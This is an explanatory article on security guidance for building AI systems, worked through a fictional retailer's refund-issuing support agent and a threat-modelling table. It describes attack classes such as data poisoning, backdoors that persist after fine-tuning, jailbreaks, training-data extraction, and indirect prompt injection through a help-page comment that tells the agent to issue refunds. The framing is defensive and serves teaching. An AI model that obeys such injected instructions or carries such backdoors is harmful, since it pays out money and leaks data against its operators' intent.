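# Secure AI development: the guidance for engineering teams and how it is taught

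## What is being built and what can go wrong

Secure AI development is the practice of protecting an AI system from attackers while people design, build and run it. An AI system is a model together with the software, data, tools and interfaces around it. The model is a trained mathematical object that turns an input, such as a customer's question, into an output, such as an answer. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it behaves. The work also includes protecting the pipeline, the chain of steps from collecting data through training and testing to a running model. From 2023 on, governments, standards bodies and industry groups published guidance on secure AI development.

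Many programmers now write code with AI coding assistants, and "secure AI development" can also mean keeping that code free of vulnerabilities, even when the finished program, such as a payroll system, contains no model. The subject here is building AI systems securely. The two meanings overlap when a team uses a coding assistant to write part of an AI system. In *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) make no distinction between human-written and AI-generated source code, because they assume that a team should check all of it for vulnerabilities before use.

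### A retailer's support assistant

The following sections share a fictional example. A team of eight at an online retailer builds an assistant that answers customers in a chat window. The team starts with an open-weight language model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. It then fine-tunes the model, or trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, using 40,000 old support tickets. When a customer asks a question, the system searches the retailer's help pages and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. The assistant is also an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools, because it has a tool for issuing refunds of up to £100.

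The eight are a data engineer, two machine-learning engineers, two application developers, an operations engineer, a tester and a product manager.

| Component | Where it comes from | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Downloaded from an outside developer | Machine-learning engineers |
| 40,000 support tickets | Customer-service department | Customer service decides who may see them; the data engineer looks after the team's copy |
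| Fine-tuned weights | The team's own training run | Machine-learning engineers |
| Help pages and search index | The web department writes the pages | Web department for the pages, an application developer for the index |
| Chat application and the model's standing instructions | Written by the team | Application developers |
| Refund tool | Written by the team on top of the payment system | An application developer for the tool, the payments department for the system behind it |
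| Open-source libraries | Outside maintainers | Application developers |
| Servers, access keys and logs | Rented from a cloud company | Operations engineer |
| Test results and the decision to release | The team | Tester and product manager |

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, classes the retailer as a Developer because it adapts a model and as a System Operator because it runs one. Customer service is a Data Custodian because it controls permissions on the tickets. Outside parties are harder to include in a plan. Booth and colleagues suggest that the organisations involved agree in writing which of them carries out each security practice, but a team that downloads a free model will often have a licence and no such agreement. The two machine-learning engineers then have to do any checks that the model's developer did not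 do or did not document.

### From data to a running system

To build a large language model, a developer first collects text from a great many websites, far more than anyone could read. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training text, where a token is a word or part of one. Anyone who can publish on the web can try to get something into such a collection. The retailer's tickets are a tiny set by comparison, but strangers wrote much of that text too. An attacker might want to read the tickets for the names, addresses and order histories in them, or to add to them by writing to customer service.

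Training then repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training text well. An attacker can steal the resulting file, which took an expensive computation to produce, or alter it to change the system's behaviour without touching the source code. Booth and colleagues therefore want teams to store weights, pipelines and reward models (auxiliary models that score answers during training) under the same kind of protection as code.

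Fine-tuning repeats the process on a smaller scale and produces a second set of weights, which may contain information from the tickets. The same guide recommends tracking models trained on sensitive data and deciding whether to limit access to people already cleared to see that data. A developer at the retailer who is not allowed to open the ticket archive probably should not have unrestricted use of the raw fine-tuned model either.

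Packaging bundles the model's weights with settings, libraries and loading code so that other machines can run the model. Those machines will treat the package as safe. Some model file formats can hold code that runs as soon as the file is opened, and an attacker who replaces such a file with a malicious one gains control of the server as well as the model.

Deployment puts the package on servers and connects it to the search index, the refund tool and the chat window. The system now holds valuable assets that have little to do with training, such as the keys to the payment system, expensive processors and the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation). It can also pay people money through the refund tool.

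Monitoring, the last working stage, produces logs that contain customers' conversations, often in full. An intruder may want to read these logs or delete evidence of an attack from them. The retailer's logged chats may also become training data, since they will be among next year's tickets. Booth and colleagues warn that in closed loops like this, an attacker can manipulate a system through the data it takes in. ETSI requires teams to repeat their checks on data and inputs when they revise a model in response to user feedback. It also adds a stage that project plans tend to omit, the end of the system's life, when the operator has to delete data and settings securely.

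### Where secure coding stops

Booth and colleagues write that AI systems "inherit much of the same risk as any other digital system". The usual secure programming practices of reviewing source code, controlling who can change it, and keeping commands separate from what users type still apply, but each depends on an assumption about software that does not hold for a model.

One such assumption is that programmers write the rules and data only passes through them. In a model, the training data determines the rules. If enough of the 40,000 tickets show staff granting refunds without a receipt, the assistant may learn to do the same, and a reviewer who approved every code change would have seen nothing unusual.

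Secure development practices also assume that an expert can read the thing under review. A reviewer can find the line of source code that decides whether a customer gets a refund, but a file of weights has no such line, and the NIST guide says some models may be too complex to inspect thoroughly. Version control works well for the code that defines a model's structure, but the final weights exist only after training, and teams have trouble tracking everything that went into them. The guide advises teams to apply secure practices as far as they go and to record which parts the practices do not cover.

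A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code in an afternoon, but correcting a fault in a model's weights may require training it again. Booth and colleagues therefore tell teams to account for the time and expense of rebuilding, set criteria for reverting to an earlier version, and consider being ready to stop using a model at any time. Teams also cannot rely on proofs of security. NIST contrasts machine learning with modern cryptography, where designers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions. No comparable proofs exist for the widely used learning algorithms, and most defences are used because they appear to work.

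Input to an AI system can also be harder to restrict. A web form that expects a date can reject anything else, but a support assistant has to accept any sentence a customer might write, including sentences written to mislead it.

### The main kinds of attack

*Data poisoning* means putting harmful examples into training data to change what the model learns. It can make the model worse at everything or change only its answers on one topic. NIST considers such attacks practical because the poisoned examples can be a relatively small share of the data.

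A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. Without the trigger, the model passes ordinary tests. Attackers can plant a backdoor by poisoning data, tampering with the training code or altering the weights. NIST cites research in which backdoors persisted after a downstream user fine-tuned the model, so the retailer cannot assume that fine-tuning on its own clean tickets will remove a backdoor from the model it downloaded.

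*Inputs crafted to cause errors* exploit mistakes the model already makes, without changing the model. Researchers have caused image classifiers to misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on the signs, a type of attack called evasion. A jailbreak is a similar attack on language models, using wording that gets a model past restrictions on its output. Some crafted inputs are meant only to use up computing power and slow the service for other users.

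In *extraction*, an attacker uses a model's answers to recover something its owner meant to keep private. The target may be the training data. NIST reports that certain language models revealed information such as email addresses at rates above 8%, though the models could attach an address to the wrong person. The target may also be the model itself, which an attacker queries many times to work out its weights or, more realistically, to build another model that performs about as well. The retailer's base model is already public, so model extraction matters less to it than the extraction of training data.

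*Prompt injection* is text that a language model receives as data but follows as an instruction. An attacker can type it into the chat or, in the indirect form, put it in a document that the system will later retrieve. If the retailer's help pages include customers' comments, one comment could contain an instruction to issue a refund.

NIST traces many prompt injection weaknesses to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. It likens this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web page runs as a command in the database behind it. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the database its command and the user's text separately, so that the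 database never executes the text. A language model offers no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection and should plan for some attacks to succeed.

NIST and David C disagree less than they appear to. Both describe the same cause, and NIST claims only that the flaws are similar, not that they can be fixed in the same way. David C seems to be right about the fix, which matters for design because a team that expects a complete fix will be tempted to give its model more power than it should. According to David C, the possible damage is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools. For the retailer, that is £100 multiplied by the number of refunds the tool will issue before something stops it.

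A *supply-chain compromise* reaches a team through something it takes from outside, such as a library, a dataset, a downloaded model or a plug-in, and can happen even if the team makes no mistake of its own. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2025) traced 180 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities through the software packages that language-model projects share. On average, a vulnerability affected 8.3 packages directly, 142.1 at the next level of dependency and 237.8 at the level after that. The medians were 3, 5 and 31, so most vulnerabilities affect fairly few packages and a few affect very many.

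### How much of the risk is ordinary

Counts of disclosed flaws suggest that most security problems in language-model software are traditional ones. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, collected 529 reported vulnerabilities from 77 open-source projects that people use to build and run language models. They classed 81.5% as traditional problems, such as faulty access control, and 18.5% as specific to language models. Half (50.3%) were in the application layer, the software nearest to users, 42.7% were in the layer that trains and serves models, and the remaining 7% or so were in the tools that handle data.

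*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 security advisories published on the code-hosting site GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026 and found no new class of coding weakness. The most common weaknesses were injection, where a program executes text it should have treated as data, and unsafe deserialisation, where a program rebuilds an object from a stored file without making sure the file is harmless.

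The two studies report such different figures, zero and 18.5%, because they classify flaws differently. Wang and colleagues count a model file that runs hostile code when loaded as specific to language models, because a model file is involved. Shifat and colleagues class it as deserialisation, a weakness much older than language models. They did find AI-related patterns when they took a random sample of 100 advisories and asked how an attacker would exploit each flaw. They labelled 20% as excessive agency, meaning that a model had more permissions or autonomy than was safe, and 18% as prompt injection. GitHub's records have no field for these categories, and more than a third of the sampled advisories fitted several of them.

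Both counts probably understate the security problems peculiar to AI, since they cover only published flaws in software packages. If the retailer's refund tool were a public package and failed to check who was calling it, someone could report the flaw and an advisory would follow. But a vulnerability database would have no entry for a customer talking the assistant into an undeserved refund, or for someone poisoning a set of tickets. Both also count flaws rather than attacks or losses.

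They are still a fair guide to where a new team should spend its first hours. Wang and colleagues also examined 63,243 language-model services open to the public internet and found that 45.6% had at least one known vulnerability that an attacker could exploit remotely. More than 70% of those vulnerabilities were high or critical in severity. Over 90% of the vulnerable services ran Ollama, Open WebUI or Dify, so for many operators the most useful step may have been to update one piece of software.

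## Which guidance to work from

A team that has updated its ordinary software still has to decide how to protect its data, its model's weights and the tools the model can use. Public bodies have published several long documents on the subject since 2023. The documents overlap, and few are binding. A team of eight could not follow them all, so it has to choose which to work from.

### From the 2023 guidelines to a European standard

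Much of the general guidance grew out of *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued in November 2023 with 21 partner bodies. The signatories came from 18 countries, and 17 organisations contributed, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The guidelines apply to all machine learning and cover four stages: secure design, secure development, secure deployment, and secure operation and maintenance. They are mainly for providers of AI systems, whether they host a model themselves or use someone else's through an application programming interface (API). Most of the text describes a well-run team, as in "You know where your assets reside". Readers compare their own team with this description, but there are no pass or fail criteria.

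According to NCSC and CISA, people who use an AI component, including companies that build it into their own products, usually cannot see enough of it to judge its risks. The agencies say the component's provider should therefore be responsible for the security of everyone further down the chain, and should warn them about any risk it cannot remove. The retailer is both a user and a provider, since it uses a model that someone else trained and offers an assistant to its customers.

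In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI, which became the basis for a European standard. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, published the technical specification TS 104 223 in April 2025 and adopted a revised version as the European standard EN 304 223 on 8 December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. At least five of the European standard's 13 principles have almost the same titles as headings in the 2023 guidelines.

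The standard groups its principles into five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Most principles name the roles mainly responsible for them. The principles are divided into 72 numbered provisions. 49 contain "shall", which marks a requirement for anyone claiming to conform, and the other 23 contain only "should", which marks a recommendation.

All six provisions on the supply chain are requirements, but only one of the five on human oversight and one of the four on monitoring are. An operator "shall" log what its system and its users do, but only "should" analyse those logs for signs of attack, so a company could meet the monitoring requirement without anyone reading the logs.

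ETSI's standard does not cover AI systems that academics build only for research. ETSI also acknowledges that some provisions for developers apply less well to systems involving open-source models, and refers readers to a companion guide, TR 104 128, for implementation examples. Another companion, TS 104 216, covers how to assess whether a system conforms to the provisions. The standard contains no test procedures, so a buyer who wants proof of conformity will need TS 104 216 or something similar. Both companions are informative references, so an organisation can conform to the standard without following either.

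### How the NIST supplement works

The guide by Booth and colleagues, SP 800-218A, supplements NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), which covers software of every kind. Readers need both documents. The framework has four groups of practices: preparing the organisation, protecting software, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities. Each practice is divided into tasks. The supplement rates every task as high, medium or low priority and, in most cases, adds some items specific to AI models. Items marked R are recommendations, which the organisation should carry out. Those marked C are considerations, which it should think about carrying out, and those marked N are notes with background information.

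The high-priority task PS.1.3, for example, is to protect weights and configuration data from unauthorised access and modification. Its recommendation PS.1.3.R4 is to add protections in proportion to the risk, such as encryption, digital signatures or a rule that several people must authorise access. A stricter option, consideration PS.1.1.C1, is to prevent all human access to the weights. The retailer could reasonably decline this option, because the base weights are public and two engineers have to work on the fine-tuned ones.

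The supplement has 48 tasks. Booth and colleagues took 42 from the SSDF, changing the wording of a few, and had nothing specific to AI to add to ten of them. The other six are new:

- PO.5.3 (high priority): monitor how software behaves in development environments, to catch suspicious activity.
- PS.1.2 (high): protect the data for training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning a model from unauthorised access and modification.
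- PS.1.3 (high): protect weights and configuration data in the same way.
- PW.3.1 (high): before using data, analyse it for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering.
- PW.3.2 (medium): track the provenance of the data, meaning the record of where it came from and what was done to it, and document which data have no known provenance.
- PW.3.3 (medium): include adversarial samples, inputs designed to mislead a model, in the training and testing data.

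In SP 800-218A, Booth and colleagues wrote for organisations that produce AI models, build systems on them or acquire such systems. They describe the supplement as "not a checklist to follow" and expect organisations to drop or adapt tasks according to risk, cost and feasibility. A supplier's statement that it follows SP 800-218A therefore means little until the supplier lists the tasks it chose.

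Deployment and operation are out of scope, as is most data governance. That excludes much of what worries the retailer, such as a live assistant that can pay out money. However, the tasks on responding to vulnerabilities include logging and analysing a model's inputs and outputs.

NIST wrote the supplement, SP 800-218A, to carry out Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A later order (Federal Register, 2025) told officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one. The supplement remains in use, and NIST lists it among the foundations of newer work. NIST published a draft of SSDF version 1.2 for comment in December 2025, but the supplement refers to version 1.1, so a team using it with the framework needs that version.

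### NIST's unfinished projects and their new names

Two other NIST projects often come up in discussions of AI security, and both exist only as drafts. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (IR 8596; Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. That framework lists outcomes an organisation should achieve, so the profile will probably suit a security manager better than an engineer protecting a training run. The profile also covers using AI to defend an organisation, which has little to do with building AI systems securely.

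NIST released the preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile on 16 December 2025. *Discussion Essay* (2026), which NIST wrote for a public working session in May on the profile's usability, reports more than 1,400 comments on the draft. NIST planned an initial public draft for 2026, and *Cyber AI Profile Roadmap* (2025) lists another workshop, and possibly a second public draft, between that draft and the final version. The project page still describes the profile as under development. Matthew Ferraro, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, wrote that the preliminary draft conveys NIST's current thinking and that NIST wants feedback for later versions (Ferraro, in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*). A team can read the draft for ideas, but it is too early to organise work around it.

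The other project is a set of control overlays. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls, and an overlay selects and adjusts controls from it for one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned use cases: adapting and using a generative assistant, using and fine-tuning predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and controls for developers. The retailer's assistant would fall under the first and third.

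NIST began with predictive models. It had hoped to issue a first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. NIST updated the project page in October 2026, but the newest document there is still its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an annotated outline from January.

Readers who search for either project by its old name may now miss it. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order does not require agencies to change documents they have already issued, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The Cyber AI Profile is now called the Cyber SI Profile on its project page, and the COSAiS overlays became COSIS on 20 October. Earlier drafts keep their old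 titles, as does NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to AI risks. Searching by document number, such as IR 8596 or SP 800-218A, avoids the problem.

### Lists and catalogues for everyday use

Engineers also use shorter reference works that are easier to consult mid-task. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a Top 10 list of risks for applications built on language models and a larger collection called the AI Exchange. MITRE, a US research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques against AI systems that teams use in threat modelling (working out from a design who could attack it and how). Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), released in 2023, sets out the company's own approach in six broad elements.

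These help people apply a standard but do not replace one, because they do not assign duties across the life of a system. ETSI refers to the OWASP AI Exchange under ten of its 13 principles, to ATLAS under five and to SAIF under three.

Booth and colleagues also link their tasks to OWASP's Top 10, but they used version 1.1, from 2023, and OWASP renumbered the list in its 2025 edition. LLM03 changed from training data poisoning to supply chain, and LLM10 changed from model theft to unbounded consumption, meaning uncontrolled use of computing power. A developer who looks up the supplement's references in the newer list will often find the wrong risk.

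### What the law requires

Everything described so far is voluntary for a private company unless a law or contract makes it binding. Contracts may well spread the ETSI standard further than any regulator does. A developer or operator that conforms to the standard must carry out due diligence on outside providers and should ensure that they follow it too, so one large customer can pass it on to many suppliers.

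Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures against data poisoning, model tampering, inputs crafted to cause errors and attacks on confidentiality. High-risk systems include those for sorting job applications or assessing a person's creditworthiness, as well as safety components in products such as medical devices.

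These duties were to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Developers of the largest general-purpose models have had a separate duty to protect the model and its physical infrastructure since August 2025.

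Following EN 304 223 does not prove that a system satisfies Article 15 of the EU AI Act. ETSI notes that those the standard calls developers can be "providers" under the Act, and those it calls operators can be "deployers", but the standard has no annex matching its provisions to the Act's articles.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 applies to hardware and software products on the EU market, whether or not they contain AI. Manufacturers must design them securely, handle vulnerabilities during a support period and, from 11 September 2026, report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. A high-risk AI system that is covered by this Act and meets its essential security requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act.

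The retailer's assistant, which answers questions about orders and issues small refunds, probably would not count as high-risk even if some customers live in the EU. The Cyber Resilience Act mostly excludes services that run on a company's own website, but it can cover the servers behind a product, so the retailer should take legal advice before putting the assistant into a shopping app. Data protection law is the more immediate concern, because UK and EU law both require organisations to secure personal data, such as the details in the tickets.

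### Whether AI needs separate guidance

ETSI justifies its standard by the differences between AI and traditional software, such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. A sceptic can reply that Shifat, Wang and their colleagues counted vulnerabilities and found mostly traditional flaws. Security departments already have procedures for such flaws, and working through a new set of AI documents would leave them less time for patching.

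That argument is right about software packages, but the two counts left out attacks such as data poisoning. The NIST supplement provides another rough measure. Of its 48 tasks, 42 come from the ordinary framework, and five of the six new ones concern data or weights. Counting tasks does not show how much each one matters, but it suggests that ordinary practice covers most of the work and misses a few specific tasks.

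How much a team loses by relying on ordinary security practice depends on what it handles. A company that trains a model has to protect large datasets and valuable weights, and a general software framework contains little advice on either. Ordinary practice is nearly enough for a company that only calls a model through an API, since it has no weights to guard. But that company still has to limit what the model can do, because an attacker may take control of it through prompt injection.

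Official bodies have mostly extended existing guidance. NCSC and CISA tell readers to use their guidelines alongside established security practice, and NIST built its supplement and draft profile on older frameworks. Industry groups favour this too. In *Cybersecurity Coalition, Hacking Policy Council Comment on NIST Cyber AI Profile*, two initiatives of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law supported a profile that builds on a framework companies already use.

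Because several frameworks are being extended at once, people complain that the documents overlap. The ETSI standard lists 25 other publications as references, and NIST has a supplement, a profile and a set of overlays that all deal with securing AI. The usual reply is that mappings will connect them. Booth and colleagues invite standards bodies to submit mappings to their tasks, and NIST (2025) proposed linking the SP 800-53 controls to SP 800-218A. Mappings save work for a company that has to satisfy several frameworks, because it can reuse the same evidence, but they are much less useful to a small team that has not yet decided what to read first.

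Another complaint is that the guidance sets out what to do but not how. Booth and colleagues largely accept this about their own supplement. They write that their recommendations cover the "what" and that NIST is considering adding examples of the "how" to a future version. For example, Task PW.3.1 includes anomaly detection and filtering among its recommended methods for checking data, but the retailer's data engineer could not tell from the list which method might find 50 planted tickets among 40,000.

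Standards can reasonably leave methods out of their requirements, because techniques change faster than standards can, and a method suited to 40,000 tickets may be useless on a trillion words of web text. Teams still need examples, though, and ETSI's companion guide already contains some. NIST calls its overlays "implementation-focused", but a team cannot use them until they are finished.

### Choosing by type of team

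The best starting point depends mainly on how much of the model a team controls. The table lists one document to start with and others to consult on particular points.

| Type of team | Start with | Consult as well | Law to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains its own model | SP 800-218A by Booth and colleagues, together with the SSDF | EN 304 223 from ETSI, especially for deployment and end of life | AI Act duties for general-purpose models; Article 15 if the use is high-risk |
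| Adapts an existing model | EN 304 223, as both Developer and System Operator | SP 800-218A on data, weights and acquired models; OWASP's Top 10 | Data protection law for the fine-tuning data; Article 15 if the use is high-risk |
| Calls a model through an API | The NCSC and CISA guidelines | OWASP's Top 10; EN 304 223 on permissions, testing and logging | Data protection law for whatever the team sends to the provider; Article 15 if the use is high-risk |
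| Buys a finished system | EN 304 223, as a source of questions and contract terms | SP 800-218A, for the terms in which to ask about a supplier's practices | The AI Act's duties for deployers; whether the supplier meets the Cyber Resilience Act |

A company can belong in more than one row. If the retailer later bought a system for screening job applicants, it would count as a buyer for that system and would also have high-risk duties to consider.

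The retailer is adapting an existing model for the support assistant, so it should work from EN 304 223. The standard also covers the running system and its shutdown, where SP 800-218A offers little, and its numbered requirements are easy to divide among eight people. The product manager can put the 49 provisions containing "shall" into a spreadsheet and record an owner for each, along with either the evidence that the team has met it or the reason it does not apply. The 23 recommendations can wait for a second pass, except the one on analysing logs, because the assistant pays out money and someone needs to read its logs from the first day.

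If the base model's developer has documented it poorly, the retailer has to justify in writing why it chose the model, assess the risk and put mitigating controls in place. It then has to share that documentation with end-users, including its customers, in a form they can understand. It must also tell them before it updates the model. These duties go beyond technical fixes and will take more work than the team expects, so they are a reason to prefer a well-documented model at the start.

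The standard covers model weights only briefly. Its one provision devoted to their confidentiality calls for "proportionate protections" where weights could be confidential, as the retailer's fine-tuned weights could be. The two machine-learning engineers should therefore use the NIST supplement: tasks PS.1.2, PS.1.3 and PW.3.1 to PW.3.3 for the fine-tuning run, and PW.4.4, on verifying acquired components, for the downloaded model. The application developers can use OWASP's 2025 list to review the chat application and the refund tool, along with the joint guidance on agents that government agencies issued in 2026.

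## Threat modelling a machine-learning pipeline

Threat modelling means working out who could attack a design and how, and it needs only a whiteboard and a spreadsheet. A team should start before it trains anything, while the design is still easy to change. The ETSI standard the retailer chose requires developers and operators to analyse the threats to their systems. The NIST supplement by Booth and colleagues lists risk modelling as a high-priority task (PW.1.1), which a team can carry out by threat modelling or a similar exercise, such as mapping the parts of a system that an attacker could reach.

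Neither document prescribes a method. Most threat modelling follows roughly these steps:

1. Draw how data moves through the system.
2. List the assets, meaning anything an attacker might want to steal, change or stop.
3. Mark the trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one.
4. List what could go wrong at each boundary.
5. Rank the threats.
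6. Choose a control for each threat or accept the risk.
7. Record each decision and the reason for it.
8. Decide which events will trigger a review.

### Drawing the retailer's system

Analysts usually draw a data-flow diagram. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, list its four basic elements: external entities (such as customers), processes, data stores, and the flows between them. The diagram of a machine-learning pipeline has to begin well before the running system, at the places where the data and the base model come from. The retailer in the constructed example has these flows:

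- Customer service exports the tickets to the data engineer's store.
- The machine-learning engineers download the base model and open-source libraries to a rented training server.
- The training run reads the tickets and the base model and writes the fine-tuned weights, which the operations engineer copies to the production server.
- The web department publishes help pages, and a nightly job copies them into the search index.
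- A signed-in customer types a question. The chat application adds the system prompt and passages from the index, sends everything to the model and returns the answer.
- If the model requests a refund, the chat application passes the request to the refund tool, which instructs the payment system.
- The chat application logs every conversation, and customer service files the conversations with next year's tickets.

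Most of the assets are the components the team has already listed with their owners. NCSC and CISA also count prompts, logs and assessments of a model's known failures as assets. The retailer should add the money the refund tool can pay out.

At this stage the team should also look for functions the system does not need. ETSI requires developers to manage the risk from these functions and gives the example of a model that handles several kinds of input in a system that uses only one. If the retailer's base model can read images, an attacker could hide instructions in a picture. The assistant only needs text, so the application developers can remove that threat by blocking image uploads.

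The drawing has six trust boundaries: where tickets enter the data engineer's store, where downloads reach the training server, where help pages enter the index, where customers exchange text with the chat application, where requests reach the refund tool, and where staff open the logs. The team could easily overlook the boundary in front of the refund tool, because it wrote the software on both sides. But the model's request depends on everything the model has just read, including text from strangers, so the tool should treat that request as no more trustworthy than one from the customer.

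### Aids to finding threats

STRIDE, which came out of Microsoft, is the most familiar checklist. Its name is made up of the initials of six categories:

- *Spoofing* is pretending to be someone or something else, as when a program poses as the chat application to the refund tool.
- *Tampering* is changing data or code without permission, such as editing the stored tickets.
- *Repudiation* is denying an action that nobody can prove. A customer might claim that a refund never arrived.
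- *Information disclosure* is revealing data to someone who should not have it.
- *Denial of service* is making a system unavailable, for example by flooding the assistant with very long questions.
- *Elevation of privilege* is gaining powers one should not have, such as getting the assistant to issue a refund against the rules.

The analyst identifies which categories apply to each element of the diagram. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) says this mapping makes STRIDE systematic, but warns that the method can miss threats that arise only between components. For example, the retailer's search index and refund tool might each look acceptable alone, but an instruction in a help page could pass from the index through the model to the refund tool. STRIDE is also awkward to apply to data poisoning. A fraudster who submits a misleading complaint has not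 tampered with anything in the usual sense, because the ticket form exists to accept complaints.

In 2019, Microsoft published the first version of its questions for reviewing machine-learning systems, which cover threats to data that STRIDE handles poorly. Microsoft asks reviewers to assume that an attacker may have compromised the training data or its supplier, and to explain how they would notice. It also asks whether the team trains on anything that users send in, as the retailer does. Microsoft wrote these questions before the term "prompt injection" existed, so a team building an agent has to add its own questions about tools and retrieved text.

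MITRE's ATLAS catalogue groups attacks by tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage, such as gaining access or stealing data. Its techniques are ways of achieving those aims, drawn from incidents and research. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) list 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies in the September 2025 release. That release also added a field for the strength of the evidence behind each technique. A technique graded "feasible", for example, has worked in a research or academic setting, which may justify a lower likelihood score than for an attack that criminals already use.

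ATLAS has grown since, especially in its coverage of agents. MITRE (2026) says its Secure AI project helped develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies. MITRE (2026) separately investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight, and mapped attacks to ATLAS to find the techniques that attackers depend on most. Blocking one of those techniques may stop several attacks. ATLAS is less useful for threats specific to one business, such as a false story that satisfies the retailer's returns policy.

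NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning (AI 100-2, 2025 edition) classifies attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It helps a team judge how likely an attack is, because it separates attacks that need control of training data from those that need only query access to the model. It barely covers ordinary flaws in the surrounding software. Booth and colleagues cite an earlier edition for the threat types that PW.1.1 recommends modelling: poisoned training data, malicious content in inputs and outputs, denial of service through prompts, supply-chain attacks, unauthorised disclosure, theft of weights and misconfigured data pipelines.

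Some newer methods are specific to agents. MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in 2025, divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the other agents it interacts with. The analyst looks for threats in each layer and then for threats that cross layers. This suits a company whose agents negotiate with other companies' agents, but it is a lot of structure for one assistant with one tool. *ASTRIDE* (2025) makes a smaller change by adding a category for attacks on AI agents to the six in STRIDE.

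The retailer could reasonably apply STRIDE to its diagram, check the result against the list in PW.1.1 and Microsoft's questions about data, and look up only the highest-ranked threats in ATLAS.

### The retailer's threat table

The retailer and the scores below are invented. Likelihood runs from 1 (the team would be surprised ever to see a successful attack) to 5 (it expects one every week). Impact is the damage an attack would do before anyone noticed and stopped it, from 1 (under £1,000) through 3 (about £10,000) to 5 (a loss or leak that could threaten the business). The team multiplies likelihood by impact, first for the system without the listed control and then with it.

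| Threat | Boundary | Attacker | Consequence | Likelihood × impact | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeserved refund | Refund tool | Customer with a false story | Repeated losses of up to £100 | 5 × 3 = 15 | Tool checks the order itself; staff approve anything beyond a total of £500 a day | 5 × 1 = 5: small losses within the limit |
| Personal data in answers | Chat | Anyone who keeps questioning the assistant | Names and addresses from tickets leak | 3 × 4 = 12 | Remove personal details before training | 2 × 3 = 6: removal will miss some |
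| Malicious model file | Downloads | Someone who has replaced the file | Attacker controls the training server and reads the tickets | 2 × 5 = 10 | Use a file format that cannot hold code; isolate the server | 1 × 5 = 5: a flaw in the loading software |
| Stolen logs | Logs | Thief with a staff password | Customers' conversations leak | 3 × 3 = 9 | Restrict access to two people, with a second login check | 1 × 3 = 3: misuse by either of them |
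| Direct call to the refund tool | Refund tool | Intruder on the company network | Refunds without any conversation | 2 × 4 = 8 | Accept requests only from the chat application's account; same daily limit | 1 × 1 = 1: theft of that account's key |
| Poisoned tickets | Tickets | Fraudsters who write to customer service | Assistant learns a false returns rule | 2 × 3 = 6 | Look for groups of similar tickets; test refund answers after training | 2 × 2 = 4: varied wording may escape |
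| Instruction in a help page | Help pages | Someone with a web editor's password | Assistant misleads many customers or offers them refunds | 1 × 4 = 4 | None specific; the team accepts the risk | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| Backdoor in the base model | Downloads | Someone who altered the model before release | A trigger phrase sets off hidden behaviour | 1 × 4 = 4 | Daily refund limit | 1 × 3 = 3: tests may not find the trigger |

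The daily limit is listed against three threats because it works no matter how the attacker reached the refund tool. It also follows PW.1.1, where Booth and colleagues ask teams to consider checking that a model does not make significant security decisions without a human in the loop. At the retailer, the model can request a refund, but ordinary code checks the order and a person approves anything over the limit.

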